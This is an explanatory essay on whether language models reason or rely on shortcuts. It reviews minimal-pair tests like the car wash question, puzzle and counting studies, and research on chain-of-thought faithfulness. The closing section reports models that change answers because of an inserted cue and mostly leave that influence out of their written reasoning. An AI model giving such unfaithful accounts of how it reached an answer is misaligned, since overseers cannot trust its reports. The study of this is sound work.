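GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured DRIVE for the car wash at every distance, but largely for the wrong reason. Its car wash curve still follows its coffee curve, with a correlation of 0.92. The constraint shifted its score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B and 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, and both of those models got the question wrong. But GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured walking to begin with. Its coffee score at 10 metres was only 0.9, so a shift of ordinary size took it past zero. For the tyre shop, the average shift was only half a point, and the model favoured walking at 10 metres.

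The constraint played some part, because at 100 metres this model favours walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash. It would pass a test of only those two questions. We need the whole curve to see that an irrelevant number still affects its answer.

A model can answer correctly throughout a sweep and still show this pattern. In another sweep, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper place that couldn't provide the service the person needed. Five of six models preferred the other place at every price, but their scores still tended to move with the price as they did when both places could provide the service. All these scores come from answers given without a chain of thought, so a model that writes out intermediate steps first might behave differently.

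### From claims about mechanism to claims about behaviour

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* went further in interpreting its results than the revision, which makes claims only about behaviour. Li and colleagues masked individual words in the car wash question and found that words about washing pushed the models weakly towards DRIVE, while "car" and "vehicle" pushed them towards WALK. They described such patterns as "more consistent with keyword associations than compositional inference". On their project page, which gives the first version's figures, they write, "We diagnose the mechanism". But the first version listed as a limitation that they had no access to the models' internal representations.

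The retreat is justified, because masking a word measures how an input affects an output, and different processes can produce the same effects. The machine that looked up sums and the one that carried digits responded identically to every change in the numbers. Similarly, a model might combine the goal and the distance into a proper judgement but give far too much weight to the distance. Masking the goal would then make little difference, just as it would if the model only associated keywords. Masked questions are also strange text, and a model may process them differently from normal questions.

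The size of the effects depended on how the experimenters altered the question. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues replaced "100m" with "100km" and the car wash with buying a coffee, and reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. When they used vaguer wording for both replacements, the ratio for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 9.2 to 1.2. GPT-OSS-120B, which they added in the revision, had a ratio of 0.5 with the vaguer wording, so for that model the goal mattered twice as much as the distance. In the revision, they treat the ratios as only a rough ranking.

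The first version also misinterpreted one behavioural result. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on HOB when the constraint was removed. The two GPT-OSS models did better, which Li and colleagues called "consistent with genuine reasoning". But a model that favours the easier option will also do better when that option is right. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score when the constraint applied, and it ranks eighth out of ten for selectivity on CORE-100.

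### Some shortcut fits every finite test

For any finite set of prompts with known answers, we can write a rule that gets them all right and fails on the next one. In the worst case, the rule lists the prompts, but it might instead depend on a feature that nobody thought to vary. Suppose that many of the Removed prompts contained the word "already", as in "my car is already at the car wash". A model that chose the easier option whenever that word appeared would have high selectivity, but it would still give the wrong advice to someone who wrote, "I've already had lunch and want to get my car washed."

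A test refutes only the rival explanations whose predictions turn out wrong. CORE-100 refutes a fixed preference as a complete explanation, but it can't refute the hypothesis that the model uses some shortcut or other, because that hypothesis doesn't predict any particular answers.

This vagueness counts somewhat against the sceptic. Ten minimal pairs require 20 answers, and with two options each there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. If "some shortcut or other" makes every pattern equally likely, a perfect score has a probability of about one in a million. A model that tracks the constraint and is right 95% of the time on each prompt would get a perfect score with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 376,000 to one in favour of tracking the constraint.

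But that figure far overstates the evidence that the model reasons. Training favours shortcuts that often give right answers, so shortcuts don't make all patterns equally likely. The 20 answers may also depend on one another, because a single cue could affect many of them. The calculation does show that, to weaken the evidence, a sceptic has to name a shortcut that would produce the right answers. Sceptics about language models can meet Halina's demand for independent support more easily than sceptics about chimpanzees can, because the distance sweeps are evidence that an irrelevant cue affects these models.

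Wrong answers are ambiguous too. In one series of prompts, someone needed a tyre repaired and the experimenters gradually made a nearby shop sound more suitable, ending with "a full-service gas station with a car care center". The models increasingly chose it, and the first version of the paper counted this as a failure. The revised paper draws no conclusion, because a petrol station with a car care centre may well repair tyres. A model can also fail because the wording is unnatural, because it has to choose between two options when it would otherwise ask a question, or because the task makes some other demand unrelated to the requirement. By Bayes' rule, a wrong answer is evidence against a genuine mechanism only to the extent that a system with one would be less likely to give that answer than a system without one.

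Publishing a test gradually weakens the evidence it provides. Once the prompts and answers are online, they can enter the training data of later models, and a model that has memorised them gives the same answers as one that tracks the constraint. If a memorising model would get the gift card question right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1. This is the same problem as Hans taking cues from his keeper, except that testers can't remove the memorised answers. The July results for the ten models are still as informative if none of the models had seen the prompts, but the same score from next year's models will be weaker evidence.

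### What a good test needs

Several requirements follow for anyone who designs a family of prompts:

- Researchers should name the rival explanations, and work out what each predicts, before they collect answers. Li and colleagues fixed their plan and analysis code on 10 July 2026 and published a log of five later amendments.
- The family needs some edits that should change the answer and others that shouldn't, such as a new distance to the car wash or a different order of options. A model that reacts to every edit is no better than one that reacts to none.
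- Edits that reverse the answer should change one fact and have no telltale word in common across pairs.
- People who had no part in choosing the prompts should answer them as well, to provide a fair comparison.
- The scoring mustn't depend on what the grader expects. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model the original constraint along with answers to the Removed prompts, it agreed with a simple mechanical check on only 25 of 120. Without that information, it agreed on all 120.
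- Each scenario needs several wordings, and a separate question to check that the model knows the relevant fact. Otherwise it's hard to tell a failure to use the fact from ignorance or confusion.
- Some prompts should stay private until the models have answered them, and they should include errands unlike any that people have already discussed online.

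## What have tests on families of prompts found?

Researchers ran tests of this kind years before the car wash question. The early tests found shortcuts so crude that one edit could reveal them.

### From word overlap to altered sums

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training examples, a sentence often does follow if all its words appear in the other one, so a program can do well by answering yes whenever the words overlap. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Google's BERT, a leading language model at the time, judged about 84% of the standard examples correctly, but it usually scored below 10% on the misleading pairs. Random guessing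 would have scored about 50%, so scores this low are strong evidence that BERT was using a shortcut.

Later tests kept the procedure but changed an assumption behind it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, includes addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. The carrying machine from earlier could handle this with only one number changed. Across eleven tasks, GPT-4 and other models generally did better than chance on the unfamiliar versions but worse than on the familiar ones, which fits neither pure recitation nor a fully general procedure.

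Jiang and colleagues, in *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), changed details of prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. One famous psychology question describes Linda, a politically active graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first is at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Models that answered correctly could get the question wrong when the researchers changed Linda's name to Bob.

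*GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school maths problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell by up to 65% when an irrelevant clause was added. For example, one problem asked how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

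Models used a more sensible shortcut in a test with pulleys. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, drawing code for pulley systems and asked how many times each system multiplied the force on the rope. The true values ranged from one to five. The models were exactly right only 23% to 26% of the time, but their estimates rose with the number of pulleys. Systems with more pulleys usually do multiply the force more, but this rule fails when a pulley only redirects the rope, and Robertson and Wolff had deliberately included such pulleys. The models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts, but they performed close to chance when the other system was properly connected and passed no force to the weight.

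### A network that could have learned the rule

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues tested whether these programs used shortcuts because they were incapable of anything better. Their puzzles give some facts and some "if … then" rules and ask whether a statement follows. They first proved that a network of BERT's design can solve every puzzle of the kind they used, by working out parameter settings that carry out the correct procedure. Then they trained the network on examples to see whether it would learn such settings by itself.

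One method of generating the puzzles picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows from them. The other decides at random which statements will be true and then picks rules that fit. Both methods can produce the same puzzles, but they differ in which kinds they produce most often. After training on puzzles from one method, the network was almost perfect on new puzzles from that method but much worse on puzzles from the other. A network that had learned the correct procedure would have done equally well on both.

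The network had learned statistical features. For example, a statement is more likely to follow in a randomly generated puzzle with many rules, because more rules allow more conclusions. A network can use the number of rules to guess the answer without applying any of them. Removing one such feature from the training puzzles leaves others, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can remove them all at once.

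So we can infer little about what a network has learned from a proof that it can represent a correct procedure, or from a near-perfect score on new puzzles made by the same method as its training puzzles. But BERT is tiny by today's standards, and the small network described earlier did eventually learn a general way to follow chains of variables. Training may or may not produce a general procedure, so the tests on newer models matter.

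### Changing the story and changing who sees whom

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, changed both the story of a puzzle and the inference it requires, in every combination. They began with a classic puzzle in which several children, some with mud on their foreheads, can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. If there are two children and only one is muddy, the muddy child sees a clean forehead and knows at once that she is muddy. The clean child can't tell at first, but when the other child says that she knows, he can infer that she saw a clean forehead and that he is therefore clean.

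When every child can see all the others, a formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children know they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones know they are clean a round later. This puzzle is common in textbooks, as are two variants about wise men's hats and islanders' eye colours. Gabay and colleagues wrote four new stories with the same logic, including one about gymnasts who know which of the others reached a final.

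For the harder version, Gabay and colleagues drew at random who could see whom. The formula no longer applies, and the solver has to eliminate possibilities one by one. The puzzles had ten characters, at least eight of whom had the property in question. That leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 combinations, and for each the solver must work out who would have known what in the first two rounds. There were 1,400 puzzles in total, 100 for each combination of story and type. The researchers asked about the round in which the model's character first had enough information, so the right answer was always "Yes" or "No", never "I don't know".

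The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines how often the model was right when it answered "Yes" or "No" with how often it gave each answer when it should have. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between "Yes" and "No" would give about 0.5.

| Model | Everyone sees everyone, classic stories | Everyone sees everyone, new stories | Random views, classic stories | Random views, new stories |
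|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference when the formula applied, whereas earlier models had made mistakes when a name was changed. Gabay and colleagues note that this goes against the trend Jiang and Mirzadeh reported, but they didn't rerun those older tests. A perfect score on the original prompts would mean little now anyway, since those prompts have been online for years.

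All four models did far worse when the views were random. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a familiar type of problem and apply its usual solution, which they call pattern-based reasoning. Memorisation is then the extreme case, in which the model has seen the same problem before. This usefully refines the choice between reasoning and cheating. A model that uses the formula changes its answer when the number of muddy children changes, so its answer depends on some of the facts that make it correct. But the formula leaves out who can see whom, much as the partial rules for errands left out where the car was.

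The drop is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because random views make the puzzle harder as well as less familiar, so someone reasoning from first principles would also make more mistakes. The lowest scores are well below guessing, which suggests that the models often answered "I don't know". A solver that started the right deduction but failed to finish it would give the same answer. The comparison between stories is more informative because it holds the difficulty constant. GPT-5 did better with gymnasts and the other new stories than with muddy children, perhaps because the famous stories led it to use the famous solution where it no longer applied. GPT-5-nano did worse with the new stories, so familiarity did not affect the two models in the same way.

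Five other models scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy-children puzzle, no better than guessing, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the best models on CORE-100. The prompt told models to give the answer first and then explain it. The four models in the table write a chain of thought before they answer by default, but these five probably had to answer without one. If so, their low scores measure what they can do in a single step, and Claude Opus 4.6 might do much better with extended reasoning switched on.

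### When the evidence contradicts intuition

In a well-known experiment, fining parents who picked up their children late from day care increased lateness instead of reducing it, apparently because parents came to treat the fine as a price. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 published findings about the effects of policies, some obvious, some surprising and some that could have gone either way. Four models answered questions about each finding under five different prompts, ten times per prompt, for a total of 8,000 answers.

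Unlike the answer to the car wash question, the fact that the fine backfired can't be deduced from a description of the situation, because it depends on how parents at the day-care centre actually behaved. Remembering the study would therefore be a good way to answer. These questions test whether a general association, such as the one between fines and better behaviour, overrides what the model has read.

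Some surprising findings were hard for the models. They were right about the day-care fines only 39% of the time, and only 38% of the time about laws that let people carry concealed guns, which increased violent crime according to the study He relies on. But surprising findings weren't harder in general. Among the 26 questions that asked for the direction of an effect, accuracy was 69% for surprising findings and 68% for obvious ones.

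Step-by-step prompting helped more with the obvious findings than with the surprising ones. It raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70% to 83.8%, on the surprising ones. In He's statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 for obvious findings and about 5 for surprising ones. He suggests that the first step often starts from the intuitive answer and the later steps only partly correct it. This is plausible, but only eight of the surprising findings had questions about direction, and the three people who checked which findings were obvious or surprising agreed only moderately.

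He also tested whether models did better on more famous studies, as measured by citations. There was no significant effect (p = 0.84), and He takes this as evidence that the models weren't simply reciting known results. The evidence is weak, because He chose only studies prominent enough that the models had probably been trained on them, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The day-care result is more informative, because that experiment is one of the most cited in behavioural economics. Being trained on a finding evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

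Two of the prompts worked like the edits in a minimal pair, since they left the policy and its effect unchanged. Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered its accuracy on questions about the direction of an effect from 72% to 53%, mostly because it answered "no significant change" more often. Falsely telling it that analysts agreed the policy had done nothing lowered its accuracy to 34%. One could defend some deference to analysts, but being called an econometrician is no reason to change an answer about the effect of day-care fines.

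The four models differed widely in accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right about the direction of surprising effects 94.5% of the time across all five prompts, and the older GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time. He left every model on its default settings, so the figures compare prompts that ask for written steps with prompts that don't. They don't measure the effect of switching extended reasoning on or off.

### Questions without a single right answer

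In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 611 questions from Randall Munroe's website and from forums about invented worlds and alternative history, and kept 220. One question of this type is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Such questions have many reasonable answers, so Wang and colleagues graded the explanation.

Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. It broke each answer into claims and counted how many of the causal links between them the text clearly supported. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as sticking to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last of six with 52.0. The same six models got 90% to 93% on an existing test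 of short questions with an imaginary premise, and 77% to 86% on another with formally defined causes and effects.

The grader was told to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and it gave no credit for links that a reader would have to fill in, so a concise writer would lose points for skipping obvious steps. A score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the reasoning was wrong. The grader's scores correlated well with human graders' scores (0.83, against 0.94 between the humans), and a grader from a different company ranked the models in the same order. But without answers written by people to compare with, we can't tell what a good score is.

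The weak answers are more relevant here than the averages. Wang and colleagues sorted answers that scored below 60 by fault, and for every model the most common fault was a missing link between cause and consequence. Another was returning to real-world assumptions after accepting the imaginary premise, which ranged from 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers to 39% of those from Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This resembles mentioning the car and then recommending walking because the distance is short. However, these faults were found in the written explanations, which may not match how the models reached their conclusions.

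### Why did accuracy collapse on long puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which came from Apple in June 2025, is the most disputed of these studies. It used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simulator checked every move.

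Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1, which uses extended reasoning, with its V3, which doesn't. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, extended reasoning helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between puzzles and models, both versions scored about zero. Near that point, the models with extended reasoning also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models don't acquire general problem-solving skills.

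One reply was that the models had reached their token limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits largely to Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Lawsen also points out that the river-crossing puzzle with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs of people, so models lost marks on puzzles that cannot be solved.

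Both objections were correct, and the later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out those cases. But neither explains the rest of the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, well before the limit, as Lawsen concedes. He suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not mistakes early in a list. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Most models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, although its solution has only 11 moves. That version is the old puzzle of the jealous husbands with actors and agents in place of wives and husbands, so it can't have been entirely unfamiliar.

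A different explanation is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that a model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks:

0.9999⁸¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.44

The figures for smaller towers don't fit a constant error rate, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If we take that to mean 95%, it made a mistake about once every 600 moves. At that rate it would have solved eight disks about 66% of the time and gone wrong within the first 40 moves in only about 6% of attempts. The actual results were far worse, so mistakes must have become more frequent as the tower grew. Random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it still collapsed, and slightly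 sooner.

The remaining objection is about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and almost all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have written it from memory rather than worked it out. The program is a standard textbook exercise: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others on top of it.

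Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, failed on a solvable river puzzle with five pairs and sometimes declared it impossible. When it could write and run Python code, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs with a four-person boat. It simulated the crossings, found that its first plan failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which has no extended reasoning, used the same tool to carry out a faulty plan and didn't notice the fault. This is only one demonstration, but o4-mini's final answer depended on whether its plan obeyed the rules, as a genuine mechanism requires, although part of that mechanism was the Python interpreter.

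Khan and colleagues attribute the failures without tools to execution rather than reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that carrying out logical steps is part of reasoning, and that they wanted to know what the model itself could do. They had also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-checkers puzzle, which is like supplying the pamphlet in the Summation Room. The models still couldn't follow the method for long enough, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

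So output limits explain the failures on the largest towers, and missing tools explain why the models couldn't compensate for their mistakes. On the smaller towers they got wrong, the models failed to carry out a long procedure accurately. That is evidence against their having a reliable general algorithm for such puzzles. But it is poor evidence that they don't reason on shorter ones, just as someone who loses track in a long multiplication may still know how to multiply.

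The models in this dispute date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) gave over 100 model versions a row of one repeated letter to count, and lengthened the row until the models failed. Every model counted accurately up to some length and then abruptly failed, often answering with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. That length was far below the amount of text the model could take in. For several models, it changed with the letter or the punctuation between letters, which shouldn't matter to anything that simply adds one each time. Extended reasoning used several times as many tokens and improved the result little or not at all.

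### Which patterns recur?

The studies since 2025 used different models and settings, and these affect what we can conclude from them.

| Test | Models | Extended reasoning | What lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children and similar puzzles | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | On by default for the four models that solved the ordinary version | Random views |
| Effects of policies | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two others | Default settings, with written steps requested in some prompts | Irrelevant or misleading framing |
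| What-if questions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four others | Not compared | Long chains of causes |
| Long puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Compared on and off for two pairs | More moves |
| Counting letters | Over 100 versions | Compared on and off | Longer rows, different symbols |

Strong models with extended reasoning now do well when a problem's story or names are changed, as long as the usual solution still works. This undermines the simplest version of the cheating explanation, memorisation. Accuracy still drops when an edit makes the usual solution wrong, or when the solution takes many more steps than usual.

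Extended reasoning helps most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on the easiest of Apple's puzzles and none on the hardest. It may also explain why some models solved the muddy-children puzzle while others guessed. A result obtained with extended reasoning switched off is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with it switched on.

Irrelevant details also continue to influence answers, as the distance did in the car wash sweeps, though often only partly. A model told that it is an econometrician gets more questions wrong, but it doesn't start answering at random. This is equally hard to reconcile with a process that uses only the relevant facts and with one that ignores those facts.

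In most of these tests, a drop in accuracy could be due to unfamiliarity or to difficulty, because making a problem unfamiliar usually makes it harder too. Human results on the same problems would help to separate the two. A study of altered riddles has collected some, but none of the five tests in the table gives a comparable human score. Minimal pairs such as those in CORE-100 avoid much of this confusion because both prompts are about equally difficult.

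### Problems that no one had solved

All the tests described so far use problems with known answers. In September 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported results on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Solving two of 68 open problems is a low score, but it rules out recall more firmly than a high score on known problems could, because a model can't recall a solution that nobody had written down. Specialists call a problem open when they know of no solution, though, and one may have gone unnoticed in an old paper. The result also rules out recall only of the complete solution, since the model will have read about the techniques and similar theorems.

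A lucky guess is no more credible than recall, because a mathematical argument has many steps and a single false one can ruin it.

The model could have produced the proof in several ways. It may have derived each step from the previous ones. It may have noticed a resemblance to a known theorem and adapted that theorem's proof, as Buckner's lioness judges a new giraffe by earlier ones. Or it may have generated many attempts by association and kept one that survived checking. In that case, the attempts might not involve any logic, and only the checking would be sensitive to what makes the proof correct. Mathematicians can confirm that the proof is valid, but its validity doesn't show which of these processes produced it.

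The 66 failures don't help to identify the process either, because every mathematician who had tried those problems had also failed. When a model recommends walking to a car wash, by contrast, we can say that a competent reasoner would have done better.

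## Do the model's written steps show how it reached its answer?

Most leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer, so it seems that we could learn how a model reached the answer "drive" by reading it. A chain of thought that goes from washing the car to needing the car at the car wash looks like a record of the steps that actually produced the answer. Because it comes first, it can also affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

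However, whether the model needs the written steps to get the answer right is a separate question from whether those steps describe how it reached the answer. A student who remembers the answer to an exercise may write out a flawless derivation that she never used. Another student may get the answer only by scribbling, even though nobody could follow the scribbles as an argument.

### What a single pass can't do

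Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but depends on the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass, however many the network performs in parallel.

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups in a row, and a model has to find it after a long list of swaps. The simplest method is to do the swaps in order. The network can save layers by combining swaps in pairs, but a longer list still seems to require more layers, and the network has a fixed number. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every step is easy. Each written result goes back into the first layer as input, so the next pass can start from it. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently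 Serial Problems* (2024), depth limits how many operations a model can do in sequence when it writes no steps, while writing T steps raises the limit to T.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but more if it grows in proportion to that length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that making the layers wider is a poor substitute, because the necessary width would probably grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length. With no limit on the chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. But proving that a network could carry out a procedure doesn't establish that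 it learned to in training, as the logic puzzles in the previous section showed.

These theorems are about inputs that can grow without limit, and many rely on unproven conjectures about computation. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) considers one that needs no such conjecture, but for a 28-layer model, that theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens or more. The car wash question takes two or three steps, so these theorems don't rule out that a model reaches "drive" in one pass and then writes a chain of thought to match.

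### How well do models answer without written steps?

Kurtulush also measured how written steps affect accuracy, using three open-weight models from 2024. In one condition, the models had to answer directly, within 32 tokens for most tests, 64 for competition maths and 256 for programs. In the other, they could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy without and then with written steps.

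| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| Competition maths | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| School science questions | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| Writing short programs | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

The maths results fit the theory about depth. When the models wrote no steps, accuracy fell as problems required more operations in sequence, but it hardly changed when they wrote steps. The science questions mostly require recalling a fact, which may be why writing steps added so little, though the models may also have seen those questions in training. Depth doesn't explain why the smallest model got worse at writing programs. This is a small study by a single author, and larger models can do more in one pass.

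Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested one of those larger models, DeepSeek V3, on questions it had to answer at once. It got 54% right when it had to recall a number and add another to it, as in the age at which Mozart died plus 93. It got 61% right on questions such as the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, and 21% right when it had to recall two numbers and add them. These sums are hard to guess, and the model can't have memorised many of the totals, because the number that the question adds to the fact is random. It must often have found the fact and used it without writing anything down. The lack of a written chain of thought is therefore no evidence that a model skipped the steps.

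### Dots in place of steps

If a chain of thought helps because of what it contains, meaningless text shouldn't help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this with rows of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a network with four layers and 34 million parameters, small even for 2024, to decide whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to zero. The first digits and second digits are added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three pairs add up to zero, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

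On the harder versions of this task, the network did poorly when it had to answer immediately but got every answer right when a row of dots came first. The dots gave it extra positions at which to compute, so it could add the first and second pairs at one dot, the first and third at the next, and so on, then use all these sums to produce the answer. But a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer, as a written number does. Dots therefore let a network do more computation in parallel but not in sequence, and Pfau and colleagues point out that dots wouldn't help with problems that need a long sequence of steps.

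The network also had to learn to use the dots from training examples that spelled out the sums of pairs in a fixed order. It didn't learn from chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in ordinary reasoning. The study showed that meaningless text can help a transformer, but commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

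Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. When Brauer and colleagues put dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on the Mozart type of question and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2, another large open-weight model, went from 18% to 36% on the equations. Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% at adding two recalled numbers. The examples in the prompt also contained filler, but neither model had been trained the way the small network was.

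The researchers could recover many of the intermediate results from the network's internal values at the dots. So these models were carrying out several steps, none of which appeared in the visible text. A model that can do this over a row of dots can presumably also do it over sensible sentences about something else.

### Wrong steps and right answers

Unlike dots, a chain of thought has content, and that content can be wrong. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models to solve planning problems by writing out the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a plan. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether such a record is valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) reports that valid records were only loosely correlated with correct plans. The group then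 trained more models on records that were noisy or unrelated to the problem, and some of them did as well as the original models or better.

This can happen partly because training for reasoning models often rewards only the final answer. Any text that makes the right answer more likely then earns the reward, even if it isn't a valid argument. But these models learned a special format for one kind of problem. A general model has learned from a lot of text in which reasons support conclusions, and it may use its written steps differently.

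Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against treating the word "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought as a sign of sudden insight. They argue that the model has no internal state that could have changed, and that the next pass differs only in having one more token to read. The warning is sensible, since people often write "aha" in worked solutions, but the argument goes too far because the internal values a network computes at earlier tokens remain available at later ones. When Brauer and colleagues replaced only the values at the dots with those from another problem, the model's answers on the equations changed about 35% of the time. A model could similarly have detected a mistake before it produced "aha", though the word alone is poor evidence that it did.

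GPT-4's performance on ciphers shows that a model can need its written steps and still give an answer that doesn't follow from them. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked it to decode words in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Without written steps, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly at most shifts. When it wrote one decoded letter per line, it averaged 32%. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, accuracy fell to roughly its level without steps, so GPT-4 needed the letters and not just the extra tokens.

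Yet the answer often differed from the letters in the model's steps. At a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words correctly, but in 55 of those cases the letters in its steps spelled something else. If the steps gave S, T, A, Z, it might answer "STAY", because that is a more likely word. It also decoded 26 of 100 nonsense strings, 19 of them after incorrect steps. At a shift of 4, which is rarer online, it decoded only one nonsense string after incorrect steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model had also learned, by memorisation, to go straight from the coded word to the answer.

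### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves something out by adding a cue known to affect the answer. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and added, for example, that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. They kept only the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, then used a second model to judge whether the first had written in its chain of thought that the cue changed its answer. Just repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

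DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of these cases. DeepSeek V3, built on the same base model but without extended reasoning, did so in 7%. R1's rate depended heavily on the cue, falling to 25% when a black square marked the suggested option and 6% when the researchers had inserted a wrong answer as though the model had already given it. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models rarely or never explained why they had changed their answers. Models sometimes switch answers for no particular reason, so a few of these cases may not have involved the cue, and the true rates may be somewhat higher.

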